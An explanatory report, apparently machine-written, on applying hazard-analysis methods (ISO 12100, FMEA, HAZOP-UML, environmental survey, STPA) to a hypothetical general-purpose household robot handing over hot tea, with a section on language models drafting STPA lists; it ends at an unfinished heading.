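# Finding the safety-relevant capabilities of general-purpose robots through hazard analysis

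## General-purpose robots and the vocabulary of hazard and risk

A general-purpose robot carries out many tasks, including new ones, from instructions in ordinary language. Most industrial robots do much narrower work. For example, an engineer programs one to weld the same seams on every car body, and can study that single job for dangers before anyone switches the robot on. In this kind of study, called hazard analysis, analysts work out how a machine could hurt someone, how likely and how bad that would be, and what would prevent it.

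*Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (Sinha, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) defines a general-purpose robot as one that receives a task instruction and readings from several kinds of sensor, and changes the world in response. Its hypothetical example is a single system that cooks, folds laundry, repairs a car and looks after a sick relative. Current machines can do only part of that range, but that part is already too wide for analysts to study each task beforehand.

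### From a sentence to a movement

According to SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind debuts Gemini Robotics 2 model series for humanoid robots* (2026), many humanoid robots split the work between two AI models. An embodied reasoning model plans the task, and a vision-language-action model carries out the steps. A vision-language-action model is a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements.

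Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics models show how sharp the split between reasoning and action can be. According to *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), the reasoning model takes in text, images, video and audio but outputs only text, so it cannot move a joint by itself. The vision-language-action model in *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026) takes in text, images and numbers that describe the robot's posture, and outputs a stream of numbers that represent actions.

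Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, describes a humanoid robot, Apollo 2, that puts a watering can into a green bin on a bottom shelf. The reasoning model takes the request, observes the room and plans the steps. The vision-language-action model then makes the robot walk to the table, grasp the can, take a few steps to the shelves and release the can. The reasoning model tracks progress and can start another attempt if a step fails. The reasoning model can also use software that contains no vision-language-action model. In Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, it gets Spot, a four-legged robot, to fetch a snack by using Spot's own commands for walking and moving its arm.

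Low-level controllers sit beneath both models. These fast programs convert a requested movement into motor commands while keeping the body upright and limiting its force. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) describes the whole arrangement as a loop. Sensors measure the body and its surroundings, models select an action, controllers compute commands, motors apply them, and new measurements inform the next choice. Slow planning can run alongside fast correction of contact as long as the two stay consistent, but they do not always do so. In one of Gao and colleagues' examples, a gripper closes without securing a cup, and the cause could be an outdated estimate of the cup's position, a poor grip or a late movement. A camera image can also show an object's shape without revealing its weight or how slippery it is.

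For robots that use its on-device model, Google DeepMind recommends dividing safety among the robot's layers. The reasoning model handles dangers that depend on meaning, the low-level controllers handle collisions, balance and force, and the hardware has its own safety mechanisms. An analyst cannot assume this division holds, however. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* describes the newest vision-language-action model as balancing the robot's centre of gravity itself, which moves at least some of the balancing from the controllers to a neural network. Stopping for people can also depend on a layer that offers no guarantee. Parada reports that the reasoning model can detect someone nearby and bring the robot to a safe stop, but Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* warns that stopping of this kind "is not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

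The same design can do both narrow and very varied work. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced Google DeepMind's newest robotics model in November. The model moved the arms and hands of an Apollo 2 at two Mercedes-Benz plants while a reasoning model tracked the workflow, according to the Chinese news report *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (凤凰网, 2026). The robot picked metal brackets out of bulk bins and sorted them into containers in production order, with 96% success, though the company did not publish the number of trials. An analyst could study that job much as they would study a welding robot's. But Google DeepMind also tested the model on more than 200 other tasks, including serving food with tongs, tying bows on gift boxes and pipetting liquids.

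### An example robot

A hypothetical general-purpose robot has two arms and two legs, and it fetches, carries and tidies. It is 1.6 metres tall and has a mass of 60 kilograms. Its two arms together can lift 10 kilograms, and it walks at up to 1 metre per second, a slow human walk. People speak to it in ordinary language, an embodied reasoning model plans its actions, and a vision-language-action model moves its body. Its maker updates its software from time to time. The figures are invented, and are round numbers to keep the arithmetic easy.

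### Hazard, harm and risk

The basic vocabulary comes from *Safety of machinery* (2010), the International Organization for Standardization's general standard for machine design, known to engineers as ISO 12100. More detailed standards for particular kinds of machine build on it.

ISO defines harm as physical injury or damage to health, and a hazard as a potential source of harm. A hazardous situation is a circumstance that exposes a person to at least one hazard, and a hazardous event is an event that can cause harm. Suppose the example robot carries a mug of hot tea. The tea is a hazard from the moment someone pours it. Nobody is exposed to it in an empty kitchen, but holding the mug over a person on a sofa creates a hazardous situation. If the robot's grip slips, the slip is the hazardous event and the resulting scald is the harm. The robot's body is also a hazard, both when an arm swings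 as intended and when the robot falls unexpectedly.

Risk, unlike hazard, combines the probability of harm with its severity. A covered mug and an open mug contain the same hazard but pose very different risks.

The ISO standard uses "safeguard" narrowly, to mean a guard (a physical barrier such as a fence or cover) or a protective device (such as a sensor that detects a person and signals the machine to stop). Its broad term is "protective measure". Outside the standard, people use "safeguard" for any measure that prevents a harm or makes it less likely or less severe, and this report uses the word that way from here on. In this sense, a speed limit is a safeguard, and so is a reasoning model's refusal to pass a toddler a knife.

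The ISO standard does not cover damage to property, the environment or domestic animals, so a robot that injures a pet has not caused harm as ISO defines it.

ISO 12100 is being revised, but the 2010 edition is still in force. *EN ISO 12100 is being revised*, an article by IBF Solutions, which sells risk assessment software, reports that two drafts failed at the vote and that a third went out for public comment in August 2026. The second draft, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2025), keeps the same cycle of work, and some of its detail is useful here even though it was rejected.

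### The cycle of assessment and reduction

Under ISO 12100, a designer takes five steps in a fixed order: set the limits of the machine, identify the hazards, estimate the risk of each, evaluate whether that risk needs reducing, and reduce it if so. The designer repeats these steps as often as necessary.

The limits of the machine are set first because every later step depends on them. They include the space the machine needs and how long its parts last, but the limits on use matter most here. Intended use is use that follows the machine's instructions. Reasonably foreseeable misuse is use that the designer did not intend but that "can result from readily predictable human behaviour". In the 2025 draft, ISO lists carelessness, taking the path of least resistance and the behaviour of children as sources of such misuse. A child telling the example robot to carry the baby upstairs would plausibly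 count, since many babies weigh less than 10 kilograms. ISO also tells designers to consider whether the setting is industrial or domestic, how much training the users have, who else may be nearby, and any limits on the use of artificial intelligence, such as the type of data that trained it.

To identify hazards, the designer considers the machine's whole life, from transport to scrapping, including both normal operation and malfunctions. For each hazardous situation, the designer then estimates the severity of the harm and its probability. The probability depends on how much people are exposed, how often the hazardous event occurs, and whether someone could avoid or limit the harm.

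ISO prescribes no formula, and according to the draft, many applications allow only a qualitative estimate. As a rough calculation for the tea, with invented numbers, a robot that serves ten hot drinks a day and spills one in a thousand will spill 3.65 a year. If someone is within reach of the liquid in a third of those spills and jumps clear in half of those cases, the household can expect about 0.6 scalds a year. Multiplying the factors this way assumes they are unrelated, which they may not be. If the person on the sofa is frail and cannot jump clear, the figure for the same robot doubles to about 1.2.

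Evaluation is the judgement whether that is acceptable. If it is not, the designer reduces the risk in three steps, and the order matters.

1. The designer first changes the machine itself. Kinetic energy is ½mv², so the example robot with a full load, 70 kilograms in all, carries 35 joules at 1 metre per second and 8.75 joules at half that speed. Halving the speed therefore removes three quarters of the energy of a collision at walking pace.
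2. Guards and protective devices deal with what remains. A closed carrier could hold the mug, and a sensor could halt the arm when a hand comes near.
3. Information comes last. The handbook describes the remaining risk and might tell the owner not to order hot drinks for small children.

In the 2025 draft, ISO explains the order by how measures can fail. A property of the machine itself is likely to stay effective, but even well-designed protective devices can break or be defeated, and people may not follow instructions. ISO asks designers to consider why someone might defeat a measure, for instance because it slows the work down. The owner of a robot that halts each time a dog crosses the room would have that reason. A new measure can also introduce a new hazard. A soft covering on the fingers might prevent pinching but make mugs slip more often, and designers would then have to take the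 mug through the cycle again.

### Where open-ended requests break the first step

All of this assumes a machine with a purpose. ISO defines a machine as an assembly of parts "joined together for a specific application". The 2025 draft warns that a designer who compares a band saw for meat with one for wood must still assess the risks of the different material. But the example robot handles a different material, and often does a whole different task, with every request.

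The requests "put the blanket on the armchair" and "put the blanket on the heater" require nearly the same motion from a robot. It walks the same distance, grips the same cloth with the same force and lets go at about the same height, so an analysis of speeds, forces and collisions would give the same result for both. But putting the blanket on the heater can start a fire, perhaps long after the robot has left.

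This can happen without a malfunction. The 2025 draft adds an AI-related cause of malfunction, unintended "self-evolving behaviour", but a robot that puts the blanket exactly where its user asked has worked normally. ISO's cycle covers hazards in normal operation, as long as the designer has thought of the operation.

A maker could add blankets and heaters to a list of forbidden combinations, but the list would be very long. Sinha and colleagues give the example of a blanket on a heater, along with uncut blueberries for an infant, peanuts for someone with an allergy, plastic on a stove, and a robot that mixes bleach with ammonia because someone asked for a clean kitchen. They call this side of the problem semantic safety, because it depends on what objects, people and instructions mean, and they consider it infeasible to list all the constraints. A home with 200 kinds of object has 19,900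 possible pairs, and whether a pair is dangerous can also depend on who is present and what has happened in the room that day.

The same command can be safe in one context and dangerous in another. Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems*, give the example "bring the hot coffee to my daughter", which is more dangerous if the daughter is three than if she is thirty. They therefore judge a command together with the scene and a profile of the person served, and the profile includes an explicit list of relevant facts that the system does not have. They define a command as safe in its context if no state that the robot passes through, from start to finish, is a foreseeable hazardous situation. This clear definition applies ISO's chain from hazard to harm to single requests. Because it depends on what is foreseeable,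 someone or something still has to foresee the situation, but at the time of the request rather than during design.

Google DeepMind's documents show how awkward it is for a maker to narrow the intended use. Its on-device model has the very broad intended use of helping robots respond to linguistic instructions and act in a given environment. For its reasoning model, the company forbids safety-critical applications, including any where a malfunction could foreseeably lead to injury or property damage. Read literally, that would rule out a 60-kilogram walking robot in almost any home. Such terms may settle who is liable, but they do less to narrow the hazard analysis, because it must also cover reasonably foreseeable misuse. When a machine accepts any sentence, it is readily predictable that people will try sentences its maker did not have in mind.

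Older tools, such as hand drills, also have open-ended uses, but the person holding a drill chooses each movement and sees the result at once. The robot's user gives it only a goal, possibly from another room, and the models generate the movements.

Part of the first step still applies. The example robot can lift at most 10 kilograms and walk at most 1 metre per second, whatever its user asks for, provided that the motors or low-level controllers enforce those limits and the reasoning model cannot override them. An analyst can use the limits to bound how heavy a load the robot might drop on someone's foot, or how hard it might walk into someone. They do not help with the heater, because a blanket weighs only a kilogram or two.

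## Four hazard analysis methods applied to one robot task

ISO 12100 requires designers to identify hazards, and engineers have several methods for doing so. Four of these methods lead an analyst to quite different dangers in the same simple task. Suppose someone asks the example robot to bring a lidless cup of scalding tea to a person in an armchair. The robot picks up the cup in the kitchen, carries it to the chair and holds it out. When the person takes the cup, the robot opens its fingers and draws back its arm.

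The analyses of the tea task below are hypothetical and far from complete. Published studies of real robots give a better idea of how the methods work in practice.

### Failure mode and effects analysis

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), an analyst goes through a machine part by part, lists the ways each part can fail, and traces the effect of each failure. Dogramadzi, Giannaccini and colleagues (2014), in *Environmental Hazard Analysis*, note that engineers typically use it late in development, when they have a detailed design to work through. A few rows for the tea might look like this:

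| Part | Failure | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Force sensor in the fingers | Reads too high | The robot grips too weakly and the cup slips |
| Knee motor | Loses power | The robot falls towards the chair with the tea |
| Head camera | Freezes on an old image | The robot holds out the cup where the person's hand used to be |

Each row suggests a safeguard. For example, a second force sensor would reveal that the first had drifted.

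The tea can also spill when nothing has broken. For example, the person's knuckles might brush the cup while they reach for the handle. The finger sensors correctly register a tug, the vision-language-action model treats the tug as a grasp, and the robot lets go. An analyst could list the model as a part and "wrong output" as its failure, but that entry would cover almost everything the robot could do wrong, so it wouldn't help them decide where to look.

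Analysts can extend FMEA to cover people by applying it to tasks instead of parts. Dogramadzi and colleagues describe a study that did this for the remote driving of a search-and-rescue robot. The causes of failure included a dead camera and an operator who had lost track of the situation. The same project considered a tired rescuer who hands the robot a piece of rubble too big for its gripper, and concluded that the robot needs software to assess each piece. Estimating the rates of such failures was much harder. Published rates exist for hardware, though even these may not hold in a disaster zone. Rates for software modules and human errors are far harder to find.

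### HAZOP-UML

HAZOP, short for hazard and operability study, comes from the chemical industry of the 1970s. Analysts combine a guideword such as "more" or "reverse" with a quantity such as temperature or flow, and ask what would happen if the plant deviated in that way. "More temperature" means overheating, and "reverse flow" means a product flowing backwards through a pipe.

A robot that hands over tea has no such obvious list of quantities. Guiochet (2016), in *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML*, solves this by first describing the robot's work in UML, a standard set of diagrams for software and systems. One kind of diagram covers the robot's services, and for each service the analyst writes down what must be true before, during and after it. Another kind shows the exchanges between person and robot in order, including physical contact, and represents each one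 as a message. These conditions and messages then take the place of quantities such as temperature or flow.

For the tea, the person must have a free hand beforehand, the cup must stay upright throughout, and the person must be holding the cup at the end. Some of the resulting deviations are:

| Condition or message | Guideword | Deviation |
|---|---|---|
| The person has a free hand | No | The robot does not check, and offers the cup to someone with both hands full |
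| The person has a free hand | As well as | The person has a free hand, but also has a baby on their lap |
| Robot offers the cup | Other than | The robot offers the cup to a three-year-old in the next chair |
| Robot moves its arm at a set speed | More | The arm moves too fast and tea slops over the rim |
| Robot releases the cup | Before | The fingers open before the person has a grip |
| Robot releases the cup | No | The fingers stay closed while the person pulls |

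The analyst starts from a deviation and then looks for causes, so the early release appears on the list whether a sensor has broken or the model has misjudged a tug. The method also works before anyone has chosen the robot's parts, because it requires only a description of the task.

In each of the three research projects Guiochet reports on, the laboratory recruited one analyst and trained them in the method. The analyst drew the diagrams, and experts, including hospital doctors for the walking aid, checked them. The analyst then worked through the deviations alone, a trained colleague revised the results, and the experts reviewed the final lists. The table adds together the deviations from the two kinds of diagram that all three projects used.

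| Project | Robot | Deviations considered | Deviations with a meaningful interpretation | Hazards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHRIENDS | Arm on a mobile base that works beside people in factories | 1,694 | 768 | 21 |
| MIRAS | Walking aid that helps frail patients stand, walk and sit | 993 | 297 | 16 |
| SAPHARI | Arm on a mobile base that carries boxes of parts | 2,520 | 152 | 28 |

Each study took less than half a month of one person's work. Many deviations led to the same hazard, so over a thousand of them can be reduced to 21 entries. For the walking aid, the laboratory compared its results with those of an earlier workshop, where a safety analyst and robot experts looked for hazards without the diagrams. HAZOP-UML identified every hazard from the workshop and added others, including the robot getting in the way of medical staff during an emergency. This is encouraging, but the method's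 own developers made the comparison, and the analyst may have known the workshop's results.

The main gap is that the analysis misses hazards from anything left out of the diagrams. The tea diagrams contain a person, a robot and a cup, so no guideword leads to a dog asleep in the doorway. Guiochet concedes that neither the diagrams nor the tables explicitly mention surrounding conditions such as the level of light. Dogramadzi and colleagues had made a similar complaint about an earlier analysis of the same walking aid, which covered the robot's normal operation but no hazards from unrelated things in the room.

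### Environmental hazard analysis

Dogramadzi and colleagues at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory encountered this problem while analysing the design of a robot waiter that takes orders and delivers drinks. In six sessions between April and June 2011, they used SHARD (Software Hazard Analysis and Resolution in Design), a relative of HAZOP for computer systems. Analysts use its guidewords to consider whether a service might be missing, unwanted, early, late or wrong in value. The sessions produced sensible requirements, such as giving the robot pressure sensing independent of the task software, because a weak grip could let a drink slide out.

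However, the team had made the design easier to analyse by assuming that every drink came in a lidded cup or a bottle and that hot drinks needed no special handling. These assumptions exclude most of the tea's danger from the analysis.

The team also noticed that their discussions kept going beyond the guidewords. They could not judge how dangerous a fast-moving robot was without knowing what it might hit, since hitting a child could be much more serious than hitting a chair. The guidewords prompted them to consider faults inside the robot and things involved in its task, but not anything else that might be in the room. They called handling encounters with these other things "non-mission" tasks, and concluded that such tasks might make up most of what an autonomous robot has to do.

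Their answer was environmental survey hazard analysis, in which analysts list what the robot could meet before they examine its failures. The survey divides everything around the robot into three groups. For the tea, it could give:

- Background features, such as a raised doorstep, a wet kitchen floor or low sunlight that blinds the camera.
- Objects without goals of their own, which the analyst sorts by shape and by whether they can move, such as a charging cable across the floor, a glass door or a footstool.
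- Agents, which move with a purpose, such as a robot vacuum cleaner, a dog or a visiting toddler.

The analyst then asks how each encounter could go wrong. For example, the dog might run between the robot's legs, causing the 60-kilogram robot to fall and drop the tea.

The Bristol team tried the survey on the waiter at a workshop in September 2011. Four people who had not developed the method used it for less than two hours. The hazards they found included the robot slipping on spilled liquid, or tipping over at a doorstep and hitting someone. They proposed slower travel and sensors to monitor the floor. They needed help from the method's developers and left one column of the form blank. The team judged the session effective, but there was no comparison group, so we don't know what four people would have found in the same time without the survey. Two student projects in 2012 applied the survey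 to a rescue robot and a guide robot.

An analyst using only a survey would not identify the early release, because the person, the cup and the room are all as expected when it happens. The team therefore meant the survey to come before a conventional analysis, which would cover the robot's own failures.

The line between mission and non-mission is also hard to draw for a general-purpose robot. A charging cable is an obstacle when the robot carries tea, but it becomes part of the mission when someone says "tidy up the floor". The survey does suit such a robot in one respect, because a list of what is in the living room stays useful for every task the robot does there, while the HAZOP-UML diagrams for carrying tea have to change for laundry.

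### STPA

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) came out of Nancy Leveson's work at MIT. It starts from commands, on the premise that components can interact unsafely and cause an accident even when each has worked properly. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025) sets out STPA's four steps, which run as follows for the tea task.

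1. The analyst defines the losses and hazards. A loss harms something that people value, and here it is a scald. STPA uses "hazard" for a state of the whole system that will lead to a loss under worst-case conditions, which is closer to ISO's "hazardous situation". Hot tea is therefore not a hazard by itself, but hot tea above a person's lap in a cup that nobody holds securely is one.
2. The analyst draws the control structure, a diagram of who or what commands what, and with what feedback. The person instructs the embodied reasoning model, which instructs the vision-language-action model, which sends movements to the low-level controllers. Camera images and finger forces come back. The person is a controller too, since they decide when to take the cup.
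3. The analyst takes each command and looks for contexts in which it would be unsafe.
4. The analyst looks for loss scenarios, the causal stories that explain how each unsafe control action could come about, or how the robot could carry out a safe command wrongly.

In the third step, a command can be unsafe in four ways. For the command to open the fingers, they might be:

| How the command is unsafe | Example |
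|---|---|
| Not given | The person has a firm grip and pulls, but the fingers stay closed and the tea slops over |
| Given | The fingers open while the person is asleep |
| Too early, too late or out of order | The fingers open when the person has touched the cup but not yet gripped it |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The fingers open only halfway and catch the handle as the arm withdraws |

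The third row leads to a complete chain:

- Loss: a person suffers a scald.
- Hazard: a cup of hot tea is above a person while neither the robot nor the person holds it securely.
- Unsafe control action: the vision-language-action model commands the fingers to open before the person has a secure grip.
- Loss scenario: the person's knuckles brush the cup and the finger sensors register a tug. In the demonstrations that trained the model, a tug nearly always came from a healthy adult who already had hold of the object, so the model outputs an opening movement and the cup falls.
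- Safety constraint: the low-level controllers must keep the fingers closed until the person has carried nearly all of the cup's weight for half a second.

Engineers can test a constraint like this one. A full 0.4-kilogram cup weighs about 4 newtons, so they might require the load on the robot's fingers to stay below 0.4 newtons for half a second before release. But as the first row of the table shows, a person too weak to lift the cup would never trigger the release, and might pull at the cup until the tea spilled. The robot therefore needs another way to finish the job, such as setting the cup on a side table.

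The loss scenarios can also include broken parts. A drifting force sensor could cause the same early release, and a wet cup could slip through the fingers even if they correctly received the command to stay closed. Most of the FMEA rows can therefore reappear in the fourth step if the analyst thinks of them.

In *Considering human/machine interactions*, guidance from the University of York, Lesage applied STPA to a handover in the opposite direction, in which a worker passes a component to a collaborative robot. One command was "grab component". If the robot does not grab when it should, the production line stalls. If it grabs at high speed, it may come too close to the worker, and if it grabs before the worker has let go, the worker is in a dangerous area. Lesage also found that the robot might release a component before anything else had secured it, a hazard very similar to the one in the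 tea task. This might happen because the component was too heavy, the wrong shape or slippery, or because nobody had configured the robot to check. Lesage treated people as controllers too, so failing to train an operator also counts as an unsafe control action, which could happen if, for example, nobody noticed that a new starter needed training.

Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues (2026) combined STPA with SHARD in *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support*. Their prototype uses two robot arms to hold up patients with little upper-body strength during a breast X-ray, when radiation prevents staff from holding them. Radiographers, roboticists, computer scientists and legal experts applied the SHARD guidewords to 18 steps and decisions in the procedure and recorded 77 deviations. The STPA that followed covered only human error and listed 35 unsafe control actions by radiographers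 or patients, plus seven common errors that could occur at any stage, such as trusting the automation too much.

Many of the hazards involved bad timing or a misread signal rather than a broken component. For instance, a radiographer might accept the patient's posture before the patient was still, or a patient might move away before the arms had come to rest. The team tightened all 19 of the system's original requirements and added eight. One new requirement makes the robot wait a minimum time after any change of posture before it plans a movement or allows an X-ray, similar to the half-second rule for the tea. The analysis relied on a diagram of the procedure and expert opinion, and the team has not yet tested whether the new requirements prevent harm.

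Amazon Robotics has used STPA on machines that rely heavily on AI for perception. *Runtime Safety Engineering for AI-Driven Autonomous Mobile Robots* (Negri, 2026) analyses warehouse robots that move shelves and goods among workers at up to 2 metres per second. The analysis lists three losses, three hazards, nine unsafe control actions, nine selected loss scenarios and eight safety requirements. In one scenario, staff wear yellow vests that do not match the data used to train the perception system. The system confidently misclassifies what it sees, the robot receives no stop command, and it hits a worker.

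In another scenario, 50 robots share a system designed for 20, and its delay rises from 22 to 180 milliseconds. At 2 metres per second, a robot travels about 4 centimetres in the shorter time and 36 centimetres in the longer one. A robot that used to stop short of a person may now reach them, even though no part has failed. One resulting requirement is that 95% of stop commands must go out within 100 milliseconds after a person is detected inside the braking distance. Negri proposes a supervisor program that monitors for unfamiliar inputs, delays and failing sensors, and slows or stops the robot when it detects them. In March 2026 the analysis and simulation were still under way, and Amazon had not yet scheduled the first pilot, which would use ten robots.

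### Does STPA find more?

Leveson and John Thomas, who wrote the STPA handbook, say that STPA reveals more causal scenarios than older methods and takes less time. Raeisdanaei and colleagues repeat this claim. Stefanakos and colleagues write that people often think STPA finds all the causes that reliability-based methods identify, and others too.

The tea task gives the claim some support:

| Danger | FMEA | HAZOP-UML | Environmental survey | STPA |
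|---|---|---|---|---|
| A sensor drifts and the grip weakens | Yes | The weak grip, and perhaps its cause | No | Yes |
| The fingers open before the person has a grip | Only if a part fails | Yes | No | Yes |
| The cup goes to a three-year-old | No | Yes | If the survey lists the child | Yes |
| A dog runs under the robot | No | No | Yes | Only if the analyst thinks of the dog |

However, anyone who already knows of a danger can fit it into almost any method. The table lists the dangers each method prompts an analyst to consider, and is only weak evidence of what a real team would write down.

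The published studies do not settle the matter either. Negri says that traditional FMEA would hardly capture two of the nine unsafe control actions, in which the perception system reports the wrong position or misidentifies something with high confidence. That is plausible, but nobody ran an FMEA on the same robot to check. Several of the other scenarios, such as a laser sensor that slowly degrades or a radio link that loses an emergency stop signal, are the kind of failure FMEA is good at finding.

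The mammography study comes closest to a comparison, because Stefanakos and colleagues record which method led to each change. Of the 27 new or tightened requirements, 13 came from SHARD alone, seven from STPA alone and seven from both. These counts don't show that SHARD is the better method, because the team ran it first, on the whole procedure, and applied STPA only to human actions. But the seven changes that came only from STPA are good evidence that it can add to a guideword analysis. They include a check on the patient's wellbeing before every exposure and a clear display of whether the robot or the radiographer is in charge of the next step.

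Comparing totals across studies would be misleading because a HAZOP deviation, an STPA unsafe control action and an ISO hazard are different units. In Guiochet's study, for example, 1,694 deviations led to 21 hazards. Guiochet also sees STPA and HAZOP-UML as having different aims, with STPA tracing chains of cause and effect and HAZOP-UML only looking for hazards and hazardous situations. In this view, HAZOP-UML's diagrams also describe how a person and robot interact more naturally than STPA's diagrams of controllers do.

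The claim is therefore well founded in the comparison with FMEA, at least for accidents in which nothing breaks, because FMEA starts from something breaking. It remains unproven in the comparisons with HAZOP-UML and SHARD. A fair test would randomly assign a method to each of several similarly skilled teams, give them the same robot and the same number of hours, and compare their hazard lists with what later went wrong in use.

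### Completeness, judgement and long lists

Critics of these methods, who include the people who use them, make three main complaints.

None of the methods can prove that its list is complete. Guiochet says that no single technique finds every hazard, and Lesage notes that STPA has no criterion for when the lists of unsafe control actions and causes are finished. Dogramadzi and colleagues add that a tidy set of guidewords can look complete and mislead a manufacturer into thinking the analysis is complete too.

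One reply is to make the categories complete, even though the entries cannot be. The Bristol survey sorts objects into points, lines, surfaces and volumes, and everything with a shape must fall into one of these. In STPA, software can create an empty slot for every combination of controller, command and way of being unsafe, so nobody skips one by accident. But this covers only what somebody put into the model. If the control structure for the tea task omits a visiting nurse who also gives the robot orders, no slot will prompt the analyst to consider what happens when the nurse and the patient disagree. Similarly, the category "linear object" includes an oxygen tube, but the analyst may not think of one.

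The law does not require a hazard analysis to find every hazard. As Dogramadzi and colleagues describe UK law, manufacturers must reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable, and are not at fault for harm that nobody could have foreseen. A systematic search for hazards is evidence that they tried to foresee harm. This standard works well for a machine with one job, but it is less reassuring for a robot that accepts any request.

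The results also depend on who does the analysis. In Guiochet's three projects, the analysts gave a meaningful interpretation to 45%, 30% and 6% of the deviations they considered. The robots and diagrams also differed, so the analysts cannot account for the whole gap, but they very likely account for some of it. Surprisingly, the analyst with the lowest share produced the longest list of hazards. Guiochet acknowledges that turning deviations into a sensible list of hazards takes considerable expertise.

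Experts also make mistakes, and Raeisdanaei and colleagues point to a radiotherapy example in the STPA handbook. One of the example's hazards is that someone other than the patient receives unnecessary radiation, and one of its losses is physical injury to a patient or non-patient, but the handbook does not link the two.

The usual remedy is to involve more people. A second analyst reviewed each HAZOP-UML study, and the mammography team included people from four professions. Writing down the links from each loss to each constraint also helps, because a reviewer can then challenge one step without redoing the rest. These measures might not have helped with the hot drinks at Bristol, because the whole team shared the assumption.

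The last complaint is that the lists become too long to use. Each command can be unsafe in four ways, and each unsafe control action can have four types of loss scenario. Raeisdanaei and colleagues calculate that a small system with 20 commands could therefore produce 80 unsafe control actions and 320 scenarios. Lesage also warns that the lists can grow very rapidly.

Guiochet replies that no such explosion happened in practice, because an analyst can dismiss most deviations quickly. But those robots had nine to 15 services each. If each task of a general-purpose robot took as long to analyze as one of those services, 1,000 tasks would take one person roughly three to five years. A large company could afford that, but the robot would still receive requests outside those 1,000 tasks.

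It makes more sense to analyse the robot's basic actions. Walking, gripping, carrying and releasing recur in almost every household task, so an analyst can work out once how each could be unsafe. The rule about releasing a cup may then carry over to a bowl of soup or a pair of scissors. However, the contexts in which the robot performs these actions are still open-ended, as with the blanket and the heater. A spilled drop and a severe burn also count equally in the list until someone ranks them.

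### Language models as assistants

A language model is an obvious tool for writing long, repetitive lists. Raeisdanaei and colleagues gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, the losses, hazards and control diagram of an aircraft's wheel brakes, and asked it for 50 unsafe control actions and 50 loss scenarios. Annotators familiar with STPA rated 39 of the unsafe control actions as correct and useful, six as correct but useless and five as incorrect. They rated 49 of the loss scenarios as correct and useful and one as correct but useless. Raeisdanaei and colleagues cite earlier work in which other teams found only about half of a model's output correct, or less.

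There are two reasons to doubt the near-perfect score for scenarios. The researchers included some hazards from other systems, and 22 of the 50 scenarios were about those. One was about a satellite that fails to send back scientific data, which seems irrelevant to designing an aircraft's brakes. The annotators still marked all 22 as correct and useful. The handbook example was also public, so the model may have seen it in training.

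*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) lists the errors that such tools make when unrestricted. The tools cite safety standards that do not apply or do not exist, write constraints too vague to test, such as "the system should be safe", and keep no record of which model and prompt produced a given line.

In their own tool, a language model proposes the losses, hazards and control structure, and ordinary software then creates a slot for every way each command could be unsafe. The model must fill each slot or explain why it does not apply. Further checks reject words like "adequate" and compare any standard the model cites with a list of real ones. If errors remain, the software blocks the finished report unless an engineer overrides the block in writing.

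The choice of model still greatly affected the results. Tetteh and colleagues ran five models on an emergency brake for cars, a medical infusion pump and a landing system for drones. GPT-4o averaged 45 unsafe control actions per system and Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 183. Since the software creates the slots mechanically, most of this fourfold gap must come from how many commands each model put into its control structure, or how often it marked a slot as not applicable. The longer list is not necessarily better, but an engineer who received only the shorter one could not know what the other model had included.

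Specific instructions can prevent many of the errors. Tetteh and colleagues wrote 20 requests designed to provoke mistakes such as invented citations, and scored the answers from 0 to 2. Adding 21 rules for safety analysis to the prompt raised the average score from 1.03 to 1.85, while general advice to be helpful, harmless and honest made almost no difference. Both studies relied partly or wholly on models that are now well behind the best, so current models probably make fewer outright errors.

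Even with better models, someone would still need to check the control structure against the actual home. A model given only the text description of the tea task cannot determine that the person in the armchair has a tremor or that the nurse comes on Thursdays. Someone who knows the household has to supply those facts before any of the slots can cover them.

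## What makes a robot capability relevant to safety

Each danger in the tea task depends on something the robot can do, such as lifting a full cup, or something it cannot do reliably, such as telling a brush of the knuckles from a grasp. An analyst can therefore turn a list of dangers into a list of capabilities. For a general-purpose robot, the list of capabilities is often more useful, because a maker can test them before anyone has thought of every request the robot might receive.

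### Capability, function, success rate and permission

A capability is something a robot can do under stated conditions. The example robot can lift 10 kilograms with both arms while it stands on a level floor. It may not be able to do this on a staircase, so a description of the capability has to include the conditions.

A function is something the maker built the robot to do. The example robot's functions are fetching, carrying and tidying, but it has other capabilities too. A robot that can push a laundry basket across a room can also push over a frail person, and a robot that can fetch a key may be able to unlock the front door. An analyst who reads only the product description will miss these capabilities.

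A success rate measures how often a robot completed a task in a particular test, so it is evidence about a capability but also reflects the test. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic, gave language models control of several robot bodies, most of them simulated. The same model could look weak or strong depending on whether it set the motor forces itself, wrote a control program, or supervised a neural network already trained to move the robot. When the models steered a simulated kitchen arm directly, the best of them completed only 5.5% of the tasks. Such a low rate can mean that the model lacks the capability or that its method of controlling the arm was awkward.

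A permission is what someone allows the robot to do, which is different from what it can do. Sinha and colleagues make this distinction when they separate whether a robot should do something from whether it could. A permission can deliberately be made to depend on a capability. In *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*, Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026) consider where a remotely driven car is "able and allowed" to drive. They propose limiting it to conditions in which it could bring itself to a suitably safe stop if the radio link failed. A similar rule would let the example robot carry scalding tea only where it can always put the cup down safely.

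Forbidding a robot to do something doesn't remove its ability to do it. A rule against opening medicine bottles, for example, works only as long as the robot's reasoning model follows it. Fingers too weak to turn the cap would be a much stronger safeguard.

### Hazard-creating and protective capabilities

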